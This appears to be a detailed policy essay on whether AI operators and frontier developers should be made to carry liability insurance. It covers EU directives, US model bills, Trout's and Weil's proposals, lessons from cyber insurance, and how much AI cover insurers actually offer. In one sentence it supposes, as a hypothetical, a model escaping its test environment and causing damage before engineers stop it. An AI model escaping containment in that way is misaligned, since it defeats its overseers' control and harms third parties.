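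Under Article 5(2), the report had to examine how well the disclosure rules and the presumptions worked. It should also evaluate "the need for insurance coverage" and whether no-fault liability was appropriate for claims against operators of certain AI systems, where other EU rules did not already provide it. The Commission had to consider the effect on the adoption of AI, especially by small and medium-sized firms. Recital 31 used the word "mandatory", which the article did not, and added that the review should analyse what solutions the insurance market had developed.

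If the directive had entered into force on 1 July 2026, member states would have had until July 2028 to implement it, and the review would have been due in July 2033. Any duty to insure would then have needed a new proposal, negotiations and time to take effect.

Article 5(3) required the Commission to set up a monitoring programme and member states to send it data every year. On the same timetable, the first data would have been due at the end of 2030, giving the Commission three annual rounds before its report. The article did not specify what the data should include, but the explanatory memorandum suggested reports on court cases and out-of-court settlements, together with incident information collected under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety.

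Article 5 did not require insurers to report. In its monitoring plan, the European Commission proposed using a survey or workshops to find out whether conditions for insurers to offer cover had improved and whether demand had grown. The plan's indicators for companies included savings on insurance costs, but the plan did not list refusals, exclusions or available limits. Without those figures, the Commission could not have told whether operators could comply with an insurance mandate.

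The clause also lacked a test for when a mandate would become justified, such as a minimum number of insurers offering a given limit or a number of victims left unpaid. The Commission could therefore have found the evidence inconclusive in 2033 and postponed the decision again.

### Pressure to go further, and to stop

The European Commission reported that citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability combined with mandatory insurance, but the detailed results in the impact assessment are more mixed. Only seven consumer organisations answered the question about strict liability, and they split four to three in favour of a common EU minimum. Six opposed full harmonisation, which would have stopped countries from keeping more generous rules. Of 84 businesses, 59 opposed the common minimum, although almost all of the few small firms that responded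 individually supported strict liability.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (2024) criticised the Commission for exploring too few options and for an abridged cost-benefit analysis of strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the options it raised included strict liability with caps on what a defendant would owe. Caps would make the exposure easier to insure but would limit victims' compensation, as in the 2020 draft. The study also recommended covering general-purpose AI and eventually replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, according to the European Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*. Bertolini's 2025 study for the legal affairs committee also favoured strict liability, with a single operator held liable.

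Insurance Europe wanted the directive to rule out mandatory insurance. It repeated its 2017 objection that the market was not ready, and added that authorities can find uninsured cars through vehicle registers but have no comparable register of AI operators.

Its most interesting objection was that delay would make compulsory cover harder to provide, because more kinds of AI system would be in use by the time of the review. If so, waiting would bring more claims data, but the data would cover more varied risks. This is a good argument against one mandate for all AI, but a much weaker one against a mandate for a single class of machine, such as delivery robots, whose accidents insurers could compare.

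### Withdrawal

The Commission announced in its annual work programme on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. In May, Parliament's internal market committee, which was advising on the file, called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Axel Voss, who was again in charge of the file, wanted to continue. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*.

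Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, added that member states would have applied the rules in different ways. Neither explanation mentions insurance. A shortage of cover is also unlikely to be why the Commission dropped a proposal that did not require anyone to buy insurance. But the official reasons may be incomplete. Kroet reports that Tiemo Wölken, a member of Parliament, sued the Commission for access to documents about the decision.

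The Commission said it would draw lessons from the negotiations and left open the possibility of another approach. Meanwhile, national law still governs fault-based claims. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* argues that national courts can adapt, and that the directive would have done little about the harder problem of deciding who is at fault when an opaque system causes harm.

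### Strict liability without compulsory cover

The directive's companion proposal survived, and the EU adopted it in October 2024 as the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must still prove a defect, though courts can order disclosure of evidence and presume some facts.

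The revised directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Under Article 8(5), member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for victims who go unpaid because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or because nobody can be held liable. Preferably, these schemes should not use public money. They are optional, so a victim's protection may depend on the country.

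If the revised directive applies, the software company whose defective update causes 10,000 street sweepers to injure people is strictly liable for those injuries, but EU law does not require it to insure against them. The contractors that run the sweepers are liable only under national law, which may require proof of fault. Faure criticised the EU's environmental liability rules for the same combination of strict liability and no duty to insure.

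Many manufacturers will have insurance even if the law does not require it. The European Commission cites a 2018 study which found that about 80% of them held liability insurance. That is reassuring about ordinary products, but it does not show that the policies cover AI or have limits high enough for a fault that affects thousands of machines. The uninsured fifth may also include the firms most likely to be unable to pay damages.

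### The case for and against waiting

One clear advantage of deferring the mandate is that a firm that loses its insurance can keep operating. A mandate passed in 2022 would have applied to products that barely existed, under definitions the Commission did not trust, and operators might now be looking for compulsory cover just as insurers are excluding AI.

Postponing compulsory insurance spares operators a duty they cannot meet, but it leaves the people they injure to bear the loss if an operator cannot pay. The European Commission acknowledged that the insolvency risk could be substantial, particularly with robotics start-ups, and that any gap in liability would persist while it gathered evidence.

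Waiting will produce better data, but with gaps. Insurers will learn from the policies they sell, but under a voluntary system a disproportionate share of those go to firms with assets to protect, so the firms a mandate is meant to reach will be underrepresented. Insurers that exclude AI will collect no claims data on it, and court records will miss many losses because parties often settle privately. A mandate might have filled some of the gaps by creating demand, as the US Oil Pollution Act did for new forms of cover, but insurers might equally have refused to sell.

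A legislature that postpones compulsory insurance can still collect data. It could require insurers to report AI claims, premiums, limits, exclusions and refusals each year, and operators to report serious accidents even when nobody sues. Insurers would object to the paperwork and to revealing commercially sensitive figures, although a regulator could publish only totals. Victims of insolvent firms would still go unpaid until insurance became compulsory, but legislators would have evidence on whether a phased duty to insure could work.

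## Reading the mandates proposed for frontier AI developers

While the European Commission was putting off the question, American scholars and campaigners proposed a narrower duty on frontier developers. The best-developed versions would cover only very large harms. No mandate of this kind appears to have become law. The proposals are a model bill and a few academic schemes, and most of them don't state the required limit, which is the first figure an insurer would ask for.

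### Insurance as a condition of a permit

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill for legislators to adopt. Under the bill, a new federal agency would sort AI systems into tiers. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Section 8(e)(4) would let the agency require insurance. Under section 8(f), a plan to secure liability insurance or otherwise reduce the risk would count in an applicant's favour. Section 14(a) adds joint and several strict liability and possible punitive damages.

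The agency would therefore decide who must insure and for how much. Mowshowitz complains that applicants could spend heavily without knowing what would get them approved, and an open-ended insurance condition would add to that uncertainty. But the agency's discretion would help if insurers withdrew, because it could probably drop the condition or accept another plan. The European Parliament's 2020 text did not give operators either option.

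The Center for AI Policy published a new version a year later. Its summary, *Model Legislation* (2025), lists changes to civil liability and permits based on independent private audits, but does not mention insurance. Congress has adopted neither version.

### Borrowing from nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most complete liability scheme, modeled on the rules for American nuclear plants. Frontier developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited.

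Even under strict liability, the developer could argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Exclusive liability means victims could claim only from the developer, so if a hospital deployed a model that caused a disaster, nobody could sue the hospital.

Exclusive liability addresses Faure and Li's complaint about several parties paying to insure against the same harm. When only one party is liable, insurers can commit all their capacity to one policy. But a careless hospital would owe nothing to the people it helped to injure. Trout accepts this because operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and developers come to know far more about them than operators do.

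The cap on liability favors developers less than it seems to, because insolvency already limits what they can pay. Trout would set the cap well above that level and require insurance, so that victims could collect more than they would from an uninsured developer with unlimited liability. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

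He does not say how much of the capped amount developers must insure. A duty to insure all of a $200 billion cap would be impossible to meet, because a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, according to his later work. He leaves the uninsurable part to government reinsurance or indemnity.

The trigger is also not fully defined. Trout lists criteria that a legislature might use, such as a monetary threshold, damage to critical infrastructure or the involvement of biological weapons. The definition also covers near misses. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment and does $3 million of damage before engineers stop it, but could have reached a power grid. If that counts as a Critical AI Occurrence, the victims can sue only the developer, and the catastrophe policy pays. Otherwise, ordinary law and insurance policies apply. The scheme assigns nobody to decide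 whether an event qualifies, and victims would not know whom to sue until that was decided.

### A required limit that the market cannot meet

In his 2025 article, Trout compares two mandates. One is broad, shallow and permissive: it would require many developers and deployers to insure against many kinds of harm, with a limit of about $100 million, and would let insurers add exclusions freely. Trout expects insurers to supply this cover. They would compete for a new market, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data, while the largest companies insured themselves through captives. He thinks such a mandate would do little good.

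He prefers a mandate that would require only a few developers to insure, and only against named catastrophic risks, with a coverage limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not apply their usual exclusions for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They would also need a strong credit rating, and a developer could not use its own captive insurer.

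Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer coverage limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of coverage would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million for cyber insurance. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million.

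The preferred mandate therefore requires at least four times as much cover as insurers are likely to sell. Trout intends this gap to push developers into founding a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that must offer the cover. Trout concedes that stopping AI development because nobody could buy insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", so the mutual or the pool has to exist before the duty takes effect. If a legislature imposed the $2 billion limit before either existed, it would be banning frontier development.

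Trout's reasons for the mandate also changed between the two papers. In 2024 his first argument was that developers are judgment-proof. In 2025 he found little evidence that the largest developers are judgment-proof for the sums insurers could cover, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. He relied instead on the race for market share, safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it, the damage one company's accident would do to the industry's reputation, and founders' overconfidence.

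For companies that rich, a $2 billion policy adds almost nothing to what victims can collect. The case for making them buy it depends on whether the insurer would make them more careful.

The mandate Trout proposed in 2025 could operate under existing law, but he warns that a single insurer might do harm under a negligence rule. Courts tend to compare a defendant's conduct with industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping standards low, an incentive that strict liability removes.

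Trout has an interest in the outcome, because his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, helps insurers price and cover AI risk. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

### Insurers in place of paid auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, came to the subject of compulsory insurance through a dispute about auditing. Several legislatures have considered licensing private verifiers to check developers' safety work. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill was pending when Weil wrote about it at the end of that month, and it would need an amendment to connect verification to insurance. Connecticut has enacted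 a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from tort liability, failed.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay the verifiers. A strict verifier would lose business to a lenient one, as happened among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing verifiers does not solve this, because a government that could reliably spot lenient ones would already have much of the expertise that verifiers are meant to supply. An insurer, by contrast, pays when it misjudges a risk. Weil points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they would have to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down.

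Weil would therefore require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying, hiring specialists if necessary. The government would set the minimum cover and check the insurers' solvency and conduct, but would not have to judge any model. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would lead the insurer to reassess the developer. The developer would get no immunity in return. Weil does not choose between strict liability and negligence in this essay.

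The duty would cover only what Weil calls the "insurable layer", the harms that private capital can pay for. Above that layer the insurer is judgment-proof too. An insurer with $5 billion in capital loses the same $5 billion whether a catastrophe costs $50 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to price the difference. For these extreme risks, Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be held accountable for false ones, alongside public oversight, shared liability among developers and perhaps a government backstop. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which would shift some of the risk to investors.

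Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary and extreme losses overlap, since better protection against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce both. This is plausible for security failures but less convincing for dangers that would not produce small claims first, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

The main weakness for a drafter is that the size of the insurable layer depends on what insurers will sell, so it shrinks when they withdraw. If the law fixes the limit at $1 billion and insurers later offer only $300 million, every developer is in breach. If the law instead requires whatever the market offers, the required coverage drops just when insurers are most worried. Weil says the system is working when a developer slows down because it cannot afford the premium. That is a fair answer to a price spike that reflects the developer's own risk,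 but it does not address insurers refusing to cover any developer.

| Proposal | Who must insure | Against what | Required limit | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 model bill | Permit applicants, if the agency requires it | For the agency to decide | For the agency to decide | Strict, joint and several |
| Trout, nuclear scheme | Frontier developers | Critical AI Occurrences | No figure | Strict, exclusive and capped |
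| Trout, broad mandate (which he rejects) | Many developers and deployers | Many harms, including small ones | About $100 million | Existing law |
| Trout, narrow mandate (which he prefers) | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophic risks | About $2 billion or more | Existing law, preferably made strict and exclusive |
| Weil | Frontier developers | Harms in the insurable layer | A minimum set by government | Full liability, no immunity |

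### Liability without a duty to insure

Other proposals would change who is liable and leave insurance to the developers. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, a model bill for US states. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm if they have used more than a set amount of computing power in a training run, provisionally 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Liability is uncapped, and it is joint and several among the developers that contributed to the model. Unaffiliated deployers and users are not liable under the act but may still be liable under other law.

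The bill does not require developers to show that they can pay. If a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $30 billion of harm, the victims can collect at most $10 billion from it. Trout's $2 billion policy would raise that to about $12 billion, so even a high coverage requirement would leave about $18 billion unpaid.

Developers would presumably want insurance against this liability, but two clauses would make it harder to buy. The first adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months, across all of a developer's models. The hundredth death would bring the previous 99 under strict liability, even if the insurer had priced them as separate negligence claims. The paragraph on retroactive listing in Parliament's 2020 resolution created the same difficulty.

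The second is section 7(c)(2), which voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the act. The Future of Life Institute evidently aims this at developers that push liability onto their business customers, a practice it criticises in the bill's findings. But a liability insurance policy also requires someone else to indemnify and defend the developer, so read literally, the clause would make the policy unenforceable in the state's courts. A court might well reject that reading, but an insurer facing a $1 billion claim would have every reason to argue for it. Adding a sentence to the bill that exempts insurance would fix the problem.

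According to its critics, Illinois's SB 3444 would instead let a developer that had published the required safety reports escape liability for a catastrophe it did not cause intentionally or recklessly.

A shield like that would also undermine a duty to insure, because a developer could hold a $2 billion policy that would almost never pay out. The comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make the general point that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that does not expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it. According to the comments, making insurance compulsory does not help, because premiums stop tracking risk once safe harbours, federal preemption or weak enforcement keep claims from succeeding.

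California's SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI, takes neither approach. Signed in September 2025, it requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which focused more on liability. A less prominent state bill may require insurance, but no such bill has featured in the debate between Weil, Trout and their critics.

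### What cyber insurance did for security

Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at the Fletcher School, think insurers will do little to make AI safer. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which governments once expected to improve computer security just as fire insurance had encouraged the use of sprinklers.

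Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace that hope to a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in 2012. Insurers seemed well placed to help because they had claims data showing which protections worked, could offer discounts to companies that adopted them, and could update their terms every year. The market grew, but insurers mostly did not offer the discounts.

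Insurers could not easily see how secure their customers were. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it is off for some old accounts. So most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security paid the same as before.

Insurers could have inspected more closely, but clients and brokers disliked intrusive assessments, and a demanding insurer risked losing customers to a more lenient one. Weil expects the same pressure to corrupt paid auditors.

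Insurers also had poor data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes keep details of the company's safeguards out of the record, because a plaintiff might use them. The insurer then cannot learn from its own claims which safeguards work.

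They expect AI to be harder still, because experts disagree about which precautions work and heavy reliance on a few models creates a risk of accumulation. The exceptions are risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are visible and frequent enough to be counted. For the rest they would rely on regulation, starting with compulsory reporting of incidents, audits and tests.

This is strong evidence about how cyber insurers set prices and assess customers, but weaker evidence about whether insurance reduces breaches, because neither article compares the breach records of insured and uninsured companies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the sceptics, finding that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify what customers claimed. By contrast, Tech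 Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

### How well the replies hold up

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) answers that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some controls that every customer must have, including multi-factor authentication. This is a good point, because an insurer that refuses careless applicants gives them a reason to change, even if it charges everyone it accepts the same price. But a minimum standard gives nobody a reason to exceed it, and insurers have to know what to require. Trout's best argument that they could find out is that specialists can test a live AI model cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor.

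He also argues that even crudely priced premiums help, because a premium based on size rises as a developer deploys more widely. This discourages excessive activity even if it does not reward care. That is right, but a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size would still pay the same premium.

Trout's figures on profitability support his case less well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide, yet US cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4%. He acknowledges that this reflects careful exclusions as well as good pricing, and that it is weak evidence that insurers can distinguish one customer from another. An insurer can also make money while its customers remain insecure. Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge in ransomware claims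 to 2019, so the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation.

Weil replies that insurers can offer cover at a price they accept without knowing the exact probability of a disaster, as they did for satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history. For AI, they could base premiums on training compute, the scale of deployment and the results of safety evaluations, and charge more when a system is hard to assess. Compute and deployment scale measure size, much like the revenue figures that cyber insurers use. Only the evaluations and the surcharge would reward care, and both depend on an insurer willing to pay for a serious assessment.

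Weil expects competition between insurers to create that willingness, since an insurer that misprices the risk loses money or customers. In cyber insurance, however, competition led insurers to ask less of their customers. Weil concedes that bearing the risk is not enough by itself, and he wants developers to keep a share of each loss. The objection still weakens his proposal more than it weakens Trout's narrow mandate.

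That mandate would leave a few very large customers with one specialised insurer and no more lenient competitor. Each policy would be big enough to pay for inspections. Trout's model is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. He notes that Schwarcz, in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham, accepted that niche insurers can reduce losses effectively. According to Trout, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor years, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one every 20,000.

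Nuclear plants also had a powerful public regulator, and their technology changed far more slowly than AI does, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to their safety record. Another problem is that a mutual would be owned by the few companies it was supposed to restrain. Trout replies that no single policyholder would control the board, but if the policyholders all wanted lower standards, they could get them without any one of them having control.

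The cyber evidence therefore weighs heavily against a broad mandate that relies on competing insurers, but less against a narrow mandate with a single expert insurer, which nobody has yet set up for AI. If that single insurer lost its reinsurance or declined a developer, the developer would have nowhere else to buy the cover the law required.

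## Measuring whether insurers can supply the required cover

A drafter can test whether insurers can supply the cover a mandate requires by rewriting the mandate as the request a broker would send them. Only offers that meet every term of the request count as supply.

Under Parliament's 2020 draft, the street-sweeper contractor would need EUR 2 million of cover against strict liability for injuring strangers, with claims possible for 30 years. Under Trout's narrow mandate, a frontier developer would need $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, without some of the usual exclusions. In late 2026 the contractor can easily find a policy with a high enough limit, but may not find one with the required terms. The developer's limit is about 40 times the largest that any specialist AI insurer is reported to sell.

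### What the new exclusions remove

Business policies used to cover many AI losses because their wording did not mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). This cover began to end in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The table uses descriptions of the exclusions from Verisk, ISO's parent company, as reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

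| ISO form | Cover it amends | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

A policy with CG 40 48 could still satisfy a mandate to insure against physical harm, but one with CG 40 47 might not, even if its certificate shows the required limit.

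The definition of generative AI is broad. Lyons reports that it covers any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". A sweeper that uses image recognition only to avoid obstacles probably falls outside it. If the sweeper also takes spoken instructions through a language model, the insurer could argue that an injury arose out of generative AI, and the contractor would have to dispute that after the accident.

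The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much wider exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the exclusion would apply even if a plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved. The contractor could therefore lose its cover if a pedestrian blamed the sweeper's software, even if a worn brake turned out to be the cause. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own.

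### Filed, approved and in force

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Filing only gives an insurer the option to use the exclusions. AIG asked for permission to use them but said it had no current plans to do so. In July, the Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Jergler that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

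Later counts confirm that some insurers are excluding AI risks. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the ISO exclusion had reached thousands of general liability policies by September. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, but it could grow quickly because ISO forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

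The best-known statistic is that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from coverage. It comes from a single article, The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* (23 April 2026). Sources that repeat the figure differ on who made the requests. PYMNTS attributes them to Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. CSIS attributes them to subsidiaries of large insurers, but elsewhere calls them just "carrier requests".

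In every version, the 80% is the share of requests that regulators approved. Suppose an insurance group has five subsidiaries and each files the same exclusion in 20 states. If regulators approve 80 of those 100 requests, the approval rate is 80%, even if no policy has changed yet. The figure is good evidence that regulators rarely reject such requests, but we can infer little from it about how much cover has been lost.

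A second figure of about 80% is easy to confuse with the first. CSIS counts 112 combinations of AI harm and insurance type in a table published by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, and finds 90 of them marked as excluded. CSIS treats this as a sign that insurers are retreating. But the table is adapted from work that the broker Aon published in 2023, before the ISO exclusions existed, and many of the combinations were never plausible, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The new ISO forms also allow insurers to remove cover that the table marks as available, for bodily injury and property damage under general and product liability policies.

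*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI in September. The law firm Fenwick says some insurers are confirming AI cover in writing, while others are narrowing or removing it. One insurance lawyer told Jergler that competition may lead some insurers to charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

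A "silent" policy, which neither expressly covers nor excludes a harm, may well pay for it, but the insurer has not priced the risk. A drafter measuring supply should therefore count only policies that expressly cover the harm in question.

### What the specialists sell

Several companies now sell policies that name AI. The table combines details from CSIS with those collected by the Geneva Association (2025).

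| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI liability; ElevenLabs is a named customer | $50 million |
| Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital | Legal costs and damages from errors, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Losses when a model performs worse than an agreed standard | No figure |
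| Testudo, working with Gallagher Re and MIT | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | No figure |
| AXA XL, as an addition to cyber policies | Corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | No figure |
| PICC, a Chinese state-controlled insurer | Copyright, portrait and reputation claims over generated content | No figure |

PYMNTS reports that coverage limits in the wider specialist market range from $2 million to $50 million, and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

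The limits are high enough for the contractor, but the policies often cover the wrong risks. Most cover bad outputs, infringement and regulatory trouble, while the contractor needs cover for injuries such as a pedestrian's broken leg. Some of Munich Re's policies pay the policyholder for its own losses without requiring a legal claim, so they would not compensate a victim. A contractor could hold a $25 million policy against model errors and still be uninsured for injuries, so the regulator would have to read the policy to check.

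Many sellers also limit who can buy cover. AXA XL's addition covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but may not protect those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS notes that these users are the most likely to need cover and the hardest to assess, because neither they nor the insurer can inspect the model. AXA XL also excludes intentional and grossly negligent infringement. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act only if the policyholder can show that it complied with the Act's governance rules.

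The company that sells a policy may not be the one that pays claims. Armilla is a managing general agent, so it designs and sells policies for insurers. The two syndicates behind it carry the risk, and if they stopped, Armilla would need new backers before it could sell another policy.

In the US, a mandate that accepts only "admitted" insurers might be impossible to meet. Admitted insurers hold a state licence and generally have to file their policy forms. Rosanes reported in August that no admitted product replaced the cover that generative AI exclusions removed. Surplus lines insurers take risks that admitted insurers decline, and have far more freedom over wording and price. Sellers (2026) reports in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* that CFC's new US head sees AI as one of the forces pushing business into the surplus market. Accepting surplus insurers would make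 the mandate possible to meet, but state guarantee funds generally do not pay victims when a surplus insurer fails.

### Twenty insurers and one wording

Comparing the cover each duty requires with the largest specialist limit, $50 million, shows roughly how far it exceeds what the market offers. Weil sets no figure for his minimum, so the table uses $1 billion as an illustration.

| Duty | Required limit | Shares of $50 million needed |
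|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft, injuries from one operation | EUR 2 million | 1 |
| Trout's broad mandate | About $100 million | 2 |
| Weil's mandate, with an assumed minimum | $1 billion | 20 |
| Trout's narrow mandate | About $2 billion | 40 |

Brokers build large policies in layers. For a limit of $1 billion, one insurer pays the first $50 million of a loss, another pays the next $50 million, and so on through 20 insurers. The arrangement works as a single policy only if all 20 accept the same wording.

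Suppose the seventh insurer excludes biological harm and the other 19 do not. After a biological disaster that costs $1 billion, the first six pay a total of $300 million and the seventh pays nothing. The 13 above it may argue that they owe nothing until someone has paid the missing $50 million. Unless their contracts let the developer pay that amount itself, it can collect only $300 million of its $1 billion in cover.

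Renewal makes the required cover harder to supply. If each of the 20 insurers has a 95% chance of renewing on the same terms, and each decides independently, the chance that all of them renew is only 36%. If 25 insurers are willing and only 20 are needed, the chance that at least 20 renew is above 99%. A mandate therefore needs spare insurers, because a required limit that depends on every available insurer will probably fail within a year or two. In practice, insurers watch one another and rely on many of the same reinsurers, so the market may lose five at once.

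The specialist market has far fewer than 25 sellers of that size. CSIS names five early specialists, and if each offered $50 million to the same developer, the total would be $250 million. They would also hesitate to offer that much to several developers at once, since one attack or shared flaw could affect all of those developers. Conventional insurers could add more cover, but at the annual rates insurers mentioned to Trout, 6 to 10% of the limit, $1 billion of cover would cost $60 million to $100 million a year. Nobody has shown that those rates would hold for a limit that large.

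### What frontier developers hold

The most specific public figure for a frontier developer comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. The sources were unnamed people familiar with the policy, and because the figure is a maximum, the limits for particular harms could be lower. Still, it is consistent with what insurers told Trout, which was that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

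OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million equals six of the $50 million shares and would meet 30% of a $1 billion requirement. Anthropic agreed to a copyright settlement five times that size, $1.5 billion, and CSIS describes the company as paying from its own balance sheet. The settlement shows that a rich developer can pay a very large claim without insurance, but a copyright case is weak evidence of whether insurers would cover deaths.

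OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives. If a developer puts $500 million into a captive, the money is set aside for claims, which may help victims if the developer later fails. But it is still the developer's own money, so a legislator who counted it as market capacity would overstate how much outside insurers are willing to risk, and a captive would not satisfy Trout's narrow mandate.

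Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI and several competitors protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against injury claims. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and the model's error leads to $5 million in patient claims, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI and needs its own cover for the other $4.8 million. A mandate that extended to companies using AI would therefore add many buyers to the same small market.

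Before deciding how much cover to mandate, a legislature could require frontier developers to disclose their policy limits, exclusions and insurers to a regulator in confidence, so it need not depend on leaks.

### Nine tests of insurability

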